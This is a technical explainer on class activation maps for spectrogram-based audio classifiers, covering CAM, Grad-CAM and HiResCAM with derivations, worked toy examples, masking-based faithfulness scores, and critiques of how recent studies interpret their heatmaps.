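# Class activation maps for audio classifiers, and how to make them more faithful

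## How a class activation map is made from sound, and what it means for one to be faithful

A class activation map is a heatmap that marks which parts of a neural network's input contributed to its score for one class. Researchers first made them for photographs. If a network labels a picture "hen", the map for "hen" is brightest over the region that added most to the score, often the bird's head. Many audio classifiers convert a recording into a spectrogram, a grid of sound energy with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and process it with a type of network originally built for images, so audio researchers borrowed the mapping technique almost unchanged.

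Audio classifiers identify bird species in field recordings, tag the sounds in online videos and screen farm audio for signs of disease. Users often want to know what in a recording produced the answer. A network that labels a recording as a bittern may have responded to the bird's booming call, or to the wind in the reeds where people tend to record bitterns. A class activation map is a quick way to investigate this because it reuses numbers the network already computes. But the resulting heatmap can look sensible on a spectrogram and still highlight sound that didn't affect the output. Judging a map requires following the computation from sound to score, then checking the map against how the classifier behaves.

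### From a waveform to a class score

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. At a sampling rate of 32 kHz, one second of sound is 32,000 numbers. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) takes a short stretch of that list, called the window, and computes the magnitude (how strong the frequency is) and phase (where the wave is in its cycle) for each frequency. It then moves forward by a small step, called the hop, and repeats. A spectrogram shows only the magnitudes, with one column, called a frame, for each window. An inverse transform uses both the magnitudes and the phases to reconstruct the sound.

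CNN14 is a fair example of a typical audio classifier. Kong, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *PANNs*, trained it on about 1.9 million YouTube clips to recognise 527 kinds of sound, and *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (2024) describes it as the most commonly used network of its family. Its window is 1,024 samples (32 milliseconds) long, and its hop is 320 samples (10 milliseconds), which gives 100 frames per second. At its sampling rate of 32 kHz, this window gives 513 frequency rows, spaced 31.25 Hz apart. A longer window would separate frequencies more finely but blur the timing of events.

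Most audio classifiers then compress the frequency axis. People easily hear the difference between 200 and 300 Hz and barely hear the difference between 10,000 and 10,100 Hz, and the mel scale imitates this. One common formula for it is

$$\text{mel}(f) = 2595 \,\log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

with *f* in hertz. A mel spectrogram pools the rows of the ordinary spectrogram into overlapping bands of equal width on this scale, so the bands are narrow in the bass and wide in the treble. CNN14 uses 64 bands between 50 Hz and 14 kHz and takes the logarithm of each value. A ten-second clip becomes a grid of 1,001 frames by 64 bands.

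Kong and colleagues found that using more bands improved mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks clips that contain a sound above clips that do not. It rose from 0.413 with 32 bands to 0.431 with 64 and 0.442 with 128. They stayed with 64 to save computation.

The compression also makes the classifier harder to explain. No calculation can recover 513 rows exactly from 64, and the phases are gone too. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, point out that a mel spectrogram is therefore not invertible, so a region outlined on it can't be turned exactly into sound. They instead mark the region on the ordinary spectrogram and invert the result using the phases of the original recording.

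The classifier is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters, three cells by three in CNN14, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's learned weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. One filter might respond to a rising tone, and another to the sharp edge of a click. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces negative values with zero. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

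Between these steps the network shrinks its feature maps by pooling, which replaces each two-by-two block of cells with its average. CNN14 does this five times, reducing its maps from 1,001 by 64 cells to about 31 by 2, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 2,048.

At the end the network has to turn this stack of small grids into one number per class, the class score or logit. The scores can take any value. Where exactly one class should win, a softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

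$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class *c* and $p_c$ is its probability, or confidence. When several sounds can occur together, as in CNN14's YouTube clips, a sigmoid function converts each score into a probability separately, so the probabilities need not sum to one.

### The original map and its arithmetic

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that the route from feature maps to score is easy to trace when a network ends in two particular steps. The network first averages each feature map to a single number, which is called global average pooling. One linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight and adds the products.

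Write $A_k(t,f)$ for the value of channel *k* at time cell *t* and frequency cell *f*, and *Z* for the number of cells in a feature map. Write $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects channel *k* to class *c*, and $b_c$ for the bias, a constant that the layer adds for each class. The score is then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{t,f} A_k(t,f) \right)$$

Both operations are sums, so their order does not matter. Swapping them gives

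$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{t,f} M_c(t,f), \qquad M_c(t,f) = \sum_k w_k^c \, A_k(t,f)$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. It has one value for each cell of the feature maps, and its average equals the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, because it had little or no effect on how well their networks classified, and wrote the pooling as a sum, so their map adds up to the score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the averaged form, which differs only by the constant factor *Z*.

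For example, suppose a toy network has two channels, two time frames and one frequency cell. For some clip, the first channel has activations (3, 1) and the second has (0, 2). The class in question has weight 2 on the first channel, weight −1 on the second, and no bias.

The network averages each channel, which gives 2 and 1, and computes the score as 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The map applies the same weights to each frame before averaging. Its value is 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6 in the first frame and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 in the second. The average of these values is 3, which equals the score.

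Both channels were active in the second frame, but its value is zero because one added 2 and the other subtracted 2. A blank patch on a class activation map can therefore mean either that nothing happened at that moment or that evidence for and against the class cancelled. If the second channel's weight had been −2, the frame's value would have been −2 and the score 2. Many displays cut off negative values, and the average of the displayed map then no longer equals the score.

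High values can also be hard to interpret, because a map can correctly highlight a region where the recording is nearly silent. In *Explaining Spectrograms in Machine Learning*, James, Balamurali and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish voiced speech sounds, such as vowels, from unvoiced ones, such as "s", and drew class activation maps over the spectrograms. For unvoiced sounds, the important region was mostly below 700 Hz, roughly where the vibration of the vocal folds would appear if the sounds were voiced. The network most likely used the absence of that vibration as evidence that a sound was unvoiced.

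Even the exact version of the map accounts only for the class score. The user usually sees a probability, which under softmax also depends on the scores of all the other classes. If a stretch of sound raises every score by the same amount, it will appear in every class's map without changing any probability.

Some current audio classifiers end in the layers that the derivation requires. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind network for 14,795 classes, nearly all of them animal species. The network averages 1,536 feature maps and feeds the averages to a linear classifier. *ChiroEcho* (2026), a classifier for bat calls, applies two linear layers to the same pooled features, one for species and one for genus. If the pooling is an average, the same feature maps give an exact map for each layer, and the two maps can differ because the layers'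 weights differ. Perch 2.0 was also trained with a second classifier, which compares the feature maps with learned prototypes and takes the strongest match. One of the paper's main evaluations used this second classifier's predictions, but the exact map explains only the linear classifier's score.

CNN14 lacks the required ending in two respects. First, its global pooling adds each feature map's maximum to its average. In the toy network, the first channel is (3, 1), so its average is 2, its maximum is 3, and its pooled value is 5. The first frame contributes 4.5 of that and the second 0.5, a ratio of nine to one. A map that weights all cells of a channel equally would instead show the activations' ratio of three to one.

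CNN14 also has an extra layer of 2,048 units with a rectifier between pooling and the class scores, which is a bigger problem for the class activation map. Suppose one unit subtracts the second channel's pooled value from the first's and replaces negative results with zero, and the class score is three times that unit's output. With pooled values of 2 and 1, the unit outputs 1 and the score is 3, and a small increase in the first channel raises the score by three times as much. With pooled values of 2 and 4, the unit outputs 0, and a small increase in the first channel doesn't change the score. Because the first channel's influence depends on the second channel's value, the network has no fixed weight connecting the first channel to the class, which the formula for $M_c$ requires.

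To deal with this, Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of well-known image networks with average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks. This usually made classification one to two percentage points worse. Selvaraju and colleagues compiled figures showing that the error rate of one such network, VGG-16, rose from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent. Their own method, Grad-CAM, leaves the network unchanged and uses an average of gradients in place of each missing weight.

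### From a coarse grid to a picture

The map has very few cells, the same number as the last feature maps, so software has to stretch it, or upsample it, to lay it over a spectrogram. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which places each value at the centre of its cell and draws straight slopes between the centres. Stretched over eight columns, the toy map (6, 0) becomes 6, 6, 5.25, 3.75, 2.25, 0.75, 0, 0. The network computed only the original two numbers. The gradual fade between them comes from the interpolation and doesn't show that the evidence tapers off over time.

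CNN14 halves both axes five times, so each cell is 32 frames long and 32 mel bands high. At 10 milliseconds per frame, a cell covers 320 milliseconds and half of the mel axis. The two halves are unequal in hertz. The lower cell runs from 50 Hz to between 2.3 and 2.6 kHz, depending on which version of the mel formula one uses, and the upper cell runs from there to 14 kHz. Any map built on these feature maps, exact or approximate, has about 62 cells for ten seconds of sound.

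| | CNN14 | Perch 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 10 s | 5 s |
| Input grid (frames × mel bands) | 1,001 × 64 | 500 × 128 |
| Last feature maps (time × frequency) | about 31 × 2 | 5 × 3 |
| One cell in time | 320 ms | about 1 s |
| One cell in frequency | 50 Hz to about 2.5 kHz, or from there to 14 kHz | about 60 Hz to 1.4 kHz, 1.4 to 5.3 kHz, or 5.3 to 16 kHz |

Perch 2.0 produces a coarser map even though it starts from a finer spectrogram. A chirp that lasts 50 milliseconds and stays between 4 and 5 kHz fills about one per cent of its map cell. If that cell is bright, the chirp could have been responsible for the score, but so equally could an insect, a second bird or a gust of wind in the same second and frequency band.

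People can also read more detail into such grids than they contain. In their vowel experiment, James and colleagues fed spectrograms resized to 224 by 224 pixels into ResNet-101, an image network, and found a band of importance between 500 and 1,000 Hz for the vowel in "cat". They linked it to the vowel's first formant, a resonance of the vocal tract that they measured at 800 Hz. But a standard ResNet-101 reduces an input of that size to feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. On a linear frequency axis up to 11,025 Hz, each cell covers about 1,575 Hz. The formant may well be what mattered, but the map cannot separate it from anything else in the same cell.

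The problem is also larger than the table shows, because a cell's value depends on more sound than its position suggests. Each filter combines neighbouring cells, so the area of the input that can affect a cell grows with each layer. For CNN14's twelve convolutional layers and five poolings, that area works out to 284 frames, or about 2.8 seconds, and all 64 mel bands. Sound near the middle of the area usually has the most influence, but a low-frequency sound can still raise a cell in the upper row, and the stretched heatmap will then colour the high frequencies.

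Image researchers encountered this coarseness early. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, an image network, so that its map grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. The modified network classified images slightly worse but located objects better, with a localization error of 43.0 per cent against 49.3, and they attributed the original's higher error to its low resolution. Coarseness is arguably a bigger problem for audio, because sounds overlap and a single note spreads its harmonics up the whole frequency axis, whereas an object in a photograph usually fills one connected region and hides what lies behind it.

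### Faithful and plausible

The original map is exact only for the last two steps of the network, but a user wants to know which sound in the recording the classifier used. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies that sound correctly. It is plausible to the extent that it looks or sounds sensible to a person, regardless of what the classifier used.

*AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from poultry farming where a faithful explanation would seem wrong to an expert. A classifier sorts barn recordings into healthy and unhealthy flocks, and ventilation fans hum in all of them. If the hum differs between the barns with sick birds and the barns with healthy ones, the classifier can reach high accuracy on the hum alone. An explanation that marks the hum is then faithful, but a veterinarian would find it absurd because fan noise is not a sign of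 disease. An explanation that marks the birds' laboured breathing would make sense to the veterinarian but would misrepresent what the classifier used.

The absurd explanation is more useful because it shows that the classifier will probably fail in a barn with different fans, which the pleasing one would hide. Madabushi and colleagues want explanations that are "reliable", which for them requires faithfulness, agreement among several good classifiers, and cues that make biological sense. That is reasonable to ask of a disease detector as a whole, but it mixes the quality of the explanation with the quality of the classifier, and explanations of bad classifiers should be faithful too.

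People can judge plausibility directly. Paissan and colleagues asked 15 listeners how well an explanation corresponded to the part of the recording associated with the given class, which a listener can answer without knowing anything about the network. Judging faithfulness requires evidence from the classifier itself, and the most common way to get it is to change the input and record how the output changes.

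### The masking scores

Researchers change the spectrogram with a mask, a grid of values between 0 and 1 with the same shape as the spectrogram. They make the mask from a heatmap by rescaling the heatmap to that range, or by picking a threshold and setting everything above it to 1 and everything below it to 0. Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask, cell by cell, keeps the part that the heatmap marks, while multiplying by one minus the mask removes that part.

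The effect of a mask depends on which spectrogram it multiplies, because zero means silence in a magnitude spectrogram but not in a logarithmic one. Perch 2.0, for example, represents silence by a negative number, so a zero there stands for audible energy. Paissan and colleagues report results for masks on the mel spectrogram and for masks on the ordinary one, which they convert to mel form before passing it to the classifier.

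Most of the scores can be computed from three numbers per clip. For clip *n*, let $p_n$ be the classifier's confidence in its predicted class on the full clip, $k_n$ its confidence in the same class when it receives only the kept part, and $r_n$ its confidence in that class when the marked part has been removed. Under the definitions that Paissan and colleagues collected, the scores for *N* clips are as follows.

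Average increase is the percentage of clips on which confidence rises when only the explanation remains:

$$\text{AI} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_n \mathbf{1}[\,k_n > p_n\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score counts rises and ignores their size.

Average drop measures how much confidence the classifier loses when only the explanation remains, as a share of what it had:

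$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_n \frac{\max(0,\; p_n - k_n)}{p_n}$$

Average gain is the counterpart for rises. It divides by the room that was left above the original confidence, so that a step from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as a step from 0.50 to 0.75:

$$\text{AG} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_n \frac{\max(0,\; k_n - p_n)}{1 - p_n}$$

The faithfulness score turns to the other half of the clip and measures the confidence lost when the explanation is taken away:

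$$\text{FF} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n (p_n - r_n)$$

Paissan and colleagues describe this score as a drop in the logit. However, their formula uses the same symbol for the classifier's output as the other scores do, and average gain only makes sense if that output is a probability. It is therefore more natural to read the score as a drop in confidence, but anyone comparing values across papers should check which quantity each paper used.

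Input fidelity asks only whether the predicted class survives. Writing $c(\cdot)$ for the class with the highest output, $X_n$ for the spectrogram of the clip, $M_n$ for the mask and $\odot$ for multiplication cell by cell, it is

$$\text{Fid-In} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \mathbf{1}[\,c(X_n \odot M_n) = c(X_n)\,]$$

Two clips show how the scores behave. On clip 1, the classifier's confidence is 0.60. It rises to 0.75 when only the explanation is kept and falls to 0.20 when the explanation is removed. On clip 2, the confidence is 0.80, and it falls to 0.60 with only the explanation and to 0.70 without it.

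| Score | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Result | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase | rises, counts 1 | falls, counts 0 | 50 | higher |
| Average drop | 0 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 25% | 12.5 | lower |
| Average gain | 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5% | 0 | 18.75 | higher |
| Faithfulness score | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 | 0.25 | higher |

Input fidelity is missing from the table because it depends on the other classes. If the network uses softmax, the confidences sum to one, so a class above 0.50 must have the highest confidence. Both clips stay above 0.50 with only the explanation kept (0.75 and 0.60), so input fidelity is 1. With separate sigmoids, another class could have reached 0.90 on the masked clip, so the three numbers per clip are not enough to determine input fidelity.

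## The case for Grad-CAM on spectrograms

Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to audio usually have a trained classifier that they don't want to change. Grad-CAM works on that network as it is, whereas the original class activation map often requires new final layers and retraining. Grad-CAM also takes little computation, since it needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. Occlusion removes one patch of the input at a time and needs a new forward pass for each patch. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM is typically about ten times as efficient as such methods.

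The maps are also specific to a class. For a clip of a dog barking over traffic, a user can produce one map for "dog" and another for "traffic", whereas several older gradient methods produce nearly the same map for both. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by showing 43 online workers heatmaps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and asking which of the two each heatmap depicted. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, against 44 per cent with guided backpropagation, the older method used to sharpen it.

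### From gradients to a heatmap

The user first chooses a convolutional layer and runs the clip through the network to get that layer's feature maps $A_k(t,f)$. Most people choose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to the most complex patterns and its feature maps still have time and frequency axes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, on photographs, Grad-CAM maps located objects progressively worse at shallower layers.

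Software then computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Averaging it over the *Z* cells of a feature map gives that channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{t,f} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(t,f)}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

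$$L_c(t,f) = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c \, A_k(t,f)\right)$$

Finally, the software stretches the heatmap over the spectrogram and usually rescales it to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling can make the map for a clip with a weak class score as bright as the map for a clip with a strong score.

The toy network with the extra rectified unit shows what the gradients add. Its channels are (3, 1) and (0, 2). The unit subtracts the second channel's average from the first's, and the class score is three times the result. A small increase in either cell of the first channel raises the channel's average by half as much and the score by 1.5 times as much, so both gradients are 1.5, and so is the channel's weight. The second channel's weight is −1.5. The weighted sum is 1.5 × 3 − 1.5 × 0 = 4.5 in the first frame and 1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −1.5 in the second. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so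 the heatmap is (4.5, 0).

These weights apply only to this clip. In a clip where the second average exceeded the first, the unit would output zero, both weights would be zero, and the map would be blank. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a "partial linearization" of the network, meaning that the weights approximate everything above the chosen layer as a linear function that holds near this one input.

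If the network really does end in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the original map. Raising one cell of channel *k* by a small amount raises the channel's average by 1/*Z* of that amount, and the linear layer multiplies the average by $w_k^c$. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(t,f)} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(t,f) = \frac{1}{Z}\, M_c(t,f)$$

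Rescaling removes the constant 1/*Z*, leaving the original map without its negative part. In other networks, the gradient can vary between cells. When it does, averaging it introduces errors that later variants are meant to correct.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the image. When they kept them, the error in locating objects rose from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. But that test measures whether a map locates the object people labelled, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A user who wants to know what counted against a class needs the negative values.

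"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tested faithfulness on 2,510 photographs by measuring how closely each method's ranking of image regions matched the ranking from occlusion. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, higher than the original class activation map (0.208) and guided backpropagation (0.168), but its agreement with occlusion was still weak.

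The choice of layer also matters for audio. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) compared Grad-CAM with LayerCAM, which multiplies each cell's activation by the gradient at that cell instead of by an average gradient. They used each map to mask the input progressively and measured how the network's performance changed. Grad-CAM generally did better at the deepest layer and LayerCAM at shallower ones. Moving Grad-CAM to a shallower layer to get a finer map may therefore make the map less faithful.

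### Birdsong in a residential street

*Enhancing Sound Texture in CNN-Based Acoustic Scene Classification* (Wu and Lee, 2019), an early audio study, shows how Grad-CAM maps can suggest an idea without confirming it. Wu and Lee trained two convolutional networks to recognise 15 kinds of place, such as a metro station or a residential area, from one-second segments of sound. One network ended in fully connected layers and the other in average pooling and a linear layer. They drew Grad-CAM maps for the correct class and kept the negative values, showing evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue.

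In one recording from a residential area, birds sang during the first three seconds and left bright lines on the spectrogram. The first network's map showed no strong red or blue there. In the second network's maps, the activation was instead concentrated in a few frequency bands, but again little of it fell on distinct sounds. Wu and Lee concluded that the networks recognise places mainly by the steady texture of the background, such as traffic or a crowd, and rely less on individual events.

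They also acknowledged that they could not tell whether the events were unimportant for recognising the place or the networks had failed to learn them. Both explanations assume that the map was right and the networks made little use of the birdsong. Wu and Lee could have tested that assumption by deleting the birdsong and running the classifier again. To choose between the two explanations, they would have needed another experiment, such as training a network on the events alone to see how well those identify a place. Alternatively, the birdsong may have mattered to several channels whose contributions cancelled.

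Based on this hypothesis, Wu and Lee applied edge-detection filters to the spectrograms to bring out the background texture, then retrained both networks. With the better of their two filters, accuracy rose from 65.8 to 72.0 per cent for the first network and from 68.1 to 72.2 per cent for the second. This gain is weak evidence about what the original networks used, because an edge filter also sharpens the outline of a bird's call. A median filter from earlier work did better, at about 75 per cent for both networks.

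### What researchers did with the maps in 2026

In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate AI-generated versions of songs from versions that people had remixed, slowed down or otherwise edited. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 81 per cent on whole videos. They published Grad-CAM maps for one AI-generated clip and one edited clip of the same song. The map for the AI-generated clip was bright around harmonics and sudden onsets, while the map for the edited clip was bright elsewhere, including in the middle and upper frequencies. They took the map for the AI-generated clip to suggest that the detector does not rely only on overall loudness or average energy.

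Moroşanu and colleagues only looked at these maps, and their inference about loudness doesn't follow. Suppose a network had a single feature map that copied the spectrogram's energy, and the network's score was that map's average. The network would rely only on average energy, but its class activation map would be the spectrogram itself, brightest on the harmonics and onsets. Elsewhere, Moroşanu and colleagues write more carefully that a high value marks a region as important for the current decision and doesn't make it uniquely AI-generated or uniquely edited.

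Elsayed (2026), in *Explainable Lightweight Compact Deep Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*, drew a stronger conclusion from less evidence. The small classifier has 33,208 learned parameters and recognises seven emotions in recordings of four male speakers. In a Grad-CAM map of one spectrogram, Elsayed found the strongest activation at low to middle frequencies during expressive speech, and concluded that the model responds to meaningful emotional cues "rather than spurious patterns". But speech has most of its energy at those frequencies whatever the speaker feels. A classifier that had learned a quirk in how an actor performed "surprise" could produce the same map. Elsayed did not alter the recording to test whether the marked region affected the prediction.

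*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, examined a detector of fake speech. It aligned the maps with phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words, so that people could read the results in linguistic terms. One program transcribed each recording, and another found where each phoneme began and ended. The study then averaged the Grad-CAM values over each phoneme and each pause, once for the class "genuine" and once for "fake". The evaluation set held 680,774 recordings, with fakes from 16 kinds of attack.

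The values of the 25 phonemes that scored highest for "fake" all varied significantly from attack to attack. The vowel in "go" varied most, and the kind of attack accounted for 13.5 per cent of the variation in its values. Pauses received between 7 and 25 per cent of the total, depending on the attack. The peaks for "genuine" tended to lie near the boundaries between sounds, while those for "fake" tended to lie within the sounds. From this, Taylor and colleagues concluded that the detector relies on transitions to recognise human speech and on the steadier middle of each sound to recognise synthetic speech.

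This detector ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so Grad-CAM's weights should match the linear layer's weights up to a constant. But the detector's input comes from WavLM, a pretrained speech network that computes each moment's features partly from the surrounding speech. A peak at a boundary could therefore reflect sound from elsewhere in the sentence.

Taylor and colleagues tested the map values statistically but did not check them against the detector's behaviour. Their tests show that the values differ between attacks by more than chance would produce. The loudness of each phoneme would probably also differ between speech synthesisers, but that would not explain anything about the detector. The researchers acknowledge that Grad-CAM "does not establish direct causal attribution" and leave the phoneme-removal experiment to future work. Their result on pauses has some outside support,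 since earlier studies of silence also found it informative for detecting fakes.

Only one of the four studies compared its maps with a known answer. Schmidt, Delgado and Brendel (2026), in *A Robust, Explainable, and Efficient Deep Metric*, built a network that predicts how people would rate the quality of compressed speech or music, where 5 stands for a clean recording. It has no classes, so they replaced the class score with a loss, the distance between 5 and the predicted rating *q*:

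$$L = |5 - q|, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k} = -\frac{\partial q}{\partial A_k} \quad \text{when } q < 5$$

With the sign changed, a channel gets a positive weight if raising its values would lower the predicted quality, so the map highlights what made the recording sound worse. They also used the first convolutional layer instead of the last. The network's inputs are 11 measurements from hearing research, such as the loudness of the added noise, computed by comparing the damaged recording with the original. A map computed close to the input can therefore show the kind of damage.

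The check used two three-second recordings, each damaged in a known place. One was damaged only between 1 and 2 seconds, and the other only between 1.1 and 7.5 kHz. Both maps were concentrated in the damaged region. This rules out a gross failure, but the test was easy because several of the inputs measure the difference between the damaged and clean recordings, so they would show the damaged region even without the network.

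They also drew maps for four recordings with different kinds of damage and interpreted them by eye. Where they had filtered out the high frequencies, the bandwidth measurements were the most active, as expected. Where the damage affected the tonality, the measurement designed to detect harmonic structure in the error received little activation. The network may make little use of that measurement, or the map may be wrong, and we can't tell which by looking at the map.

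### What a rough map is good for

A rough map can still suggest useful hypotheses, because later tests can check them. Selvaraju and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and it scored only 82 per cent on a balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps suggested that it was using faces and hairstyles. To check for bias, they counted the training photographs and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They then added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose to 90 per cent, which gave further support to the hypothesis.

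A rough map can also reveal a gross error. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) describes a classifier that separates Eastern from Mexican birdsong. For the Mexican songs, Grad-CAM often highlighted the reverberation after the song had ended. The paper treats this as a flaw in the explanation and judges another method, DeepLIFT, the most interpretable for birdsong experts. But the classifier may have used the echo, perhaps because the Mexican recordings came from places with different acoustics. If so, DeepLIFT would hide the problem. The map's cells are also coarse, so they could have extended the highlighting past the end of the song. Cutting off the echo and running the classifier again would show whether the echo mattered.

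A sensible-looking map is much weaker evidence that a classifier is free of such errors, which is how Elsayed uses it. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) tests explanations of machine-sound classifiers by altering frequency bands. It notes that Grad-CAM inherits the coarse resolution of the feature maps, so a map that appears to mark a hen's breathing may be marking a fan's hum in the same cell.

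Rough maps are least suitable as evidence in a single case, because their errors can't be averaged out over many recordings. *Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Automatic Detection of Lung Diseases* (2025) reports that the maps for asthma, bronchial disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) all highlighted frequencies between 400 and 2,000 Hz, which it links to wheezes and crackles. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test about the classifier. But for one patient, the map can't show why the classifier chose asthma over COPD, since it highlights the same band for both. It also can't show whether the classifier responded to a wheeze or to some other sound in that band. A doctor would need to know whether the asthma score falls when the wheeze is removed from that patient's recording.

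## Repairing the way activation maps are weighted

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in the spectrogram, even though the classifier may treat it differently in different places. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) traced some of Grad-CAM's errors to this mismatch. They kept the weighted sum of feature maps and changed only the weights.

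### A quiet boom and a loud insect

Suppose a bittern booms quietly in a recording while an insect buzzes loudly at a much higher pitch. A toy network has one channel, which responds to any steady tone, and its feature map has two cells, one for low frequencies and one for high. The boom gives the low cell an activation of 1, and the buzz gives the high cell an activation of 3.

The network's final layer has a separate weight for each cell. For the class "bittern", the weight is 4 on the low cell and −2 on the high cell, because high steady tones in the training recordings usually came from other animals. With no bias, the class score is 4 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −2, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 12 per cent. The gradients of the class score with respect to the cells equal the weights.

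| | Low cell (boom) | High cell (insect) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | |
| Gradient | 4 | −2 | |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation × gradient | 4 | −6 | −2 |

Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average of the gradients, which is 1. Its map is therefore brightest on the insect and wrongly marks it as the best evidence for a bittern. Setting the insect's cell to zero would raise the score from −2 to 4 and the probability from 12 to 98 per cent. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient correctly shows that the boom added 4 to the score and the insect subtracted 6.

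Averaging the gradients can also erase a map. If a map's two cells had gradients of 4 and −4, the average would be zero and Grad-CAM would show nothing, even though both cells affected the score.

### HiResCAM and its proof

Draelos and Carin's method, High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping (HiResCAM), uses the multiplication in the last row of the table and adds up the results over all channels:

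$$H_c(t,f) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(t,f)} \; A_k(t,f)$$

HiResCAM needs the same forward pass and partial backward pass as Grad-CAM. Despite its name, its maps have the same resolution as Grad-CAM's, because both methods use the grid of the chosen feature maps.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful when the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a weight for every cell of every feature map, so the class score is

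$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{t,f} w_k^c(t,f)\, A_k(t,f)$$

The gradient at each cell is then that cell's weight, $w_k^c(t,f)$. Each value in the HiResCAM map is that location's contribution to the score, and the values sum to the score minus the bias. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where a coefficient multiplied by its input gives that input's contribution.

If the network averages each feature map before the linear layer, all the weights within a channel are equal, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original class activation map agree. Many popular image networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, have this design, so the fault does not occur at their last layer. It can still occur at earlier layers, where the gradient usually varies from cell to cell.

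The proof does not cover maps from earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin acknowledge this and say they know of no gradient method that guarantees class-specific, faithful maps for every network. For sensitive uses, they recommend a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without average pooling before it.

HiResCAM can fail on networks that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose a recording contains two identical calls, and the network's later layers cap the class score at 5, which either call can reach alone. With both calls present, a small change to either one doesn't affect the score, so both gradients are zero. HiResCAM's map is then blank, even though the calls are the only reason for the score. Removing both calls would reveal the error, because the score would drop.

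### The more faithful map looked worse

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They modified two image networks to end in one fully connected layer without average pooling, so that the two methods would produce different maps. They then measured how far each map was from the true contributions of the locations. HiResCAM had zero error for every class, while Grad-CAM always had some error. This result adds nothing to the proof, since HiResCAM's map is the list of true contributions.

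Their test with people is more informative. They showed pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class to 42 online workers, without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and better focused on the object. For "sofa", they chose Grad-CAM as better focused in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 13 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects.

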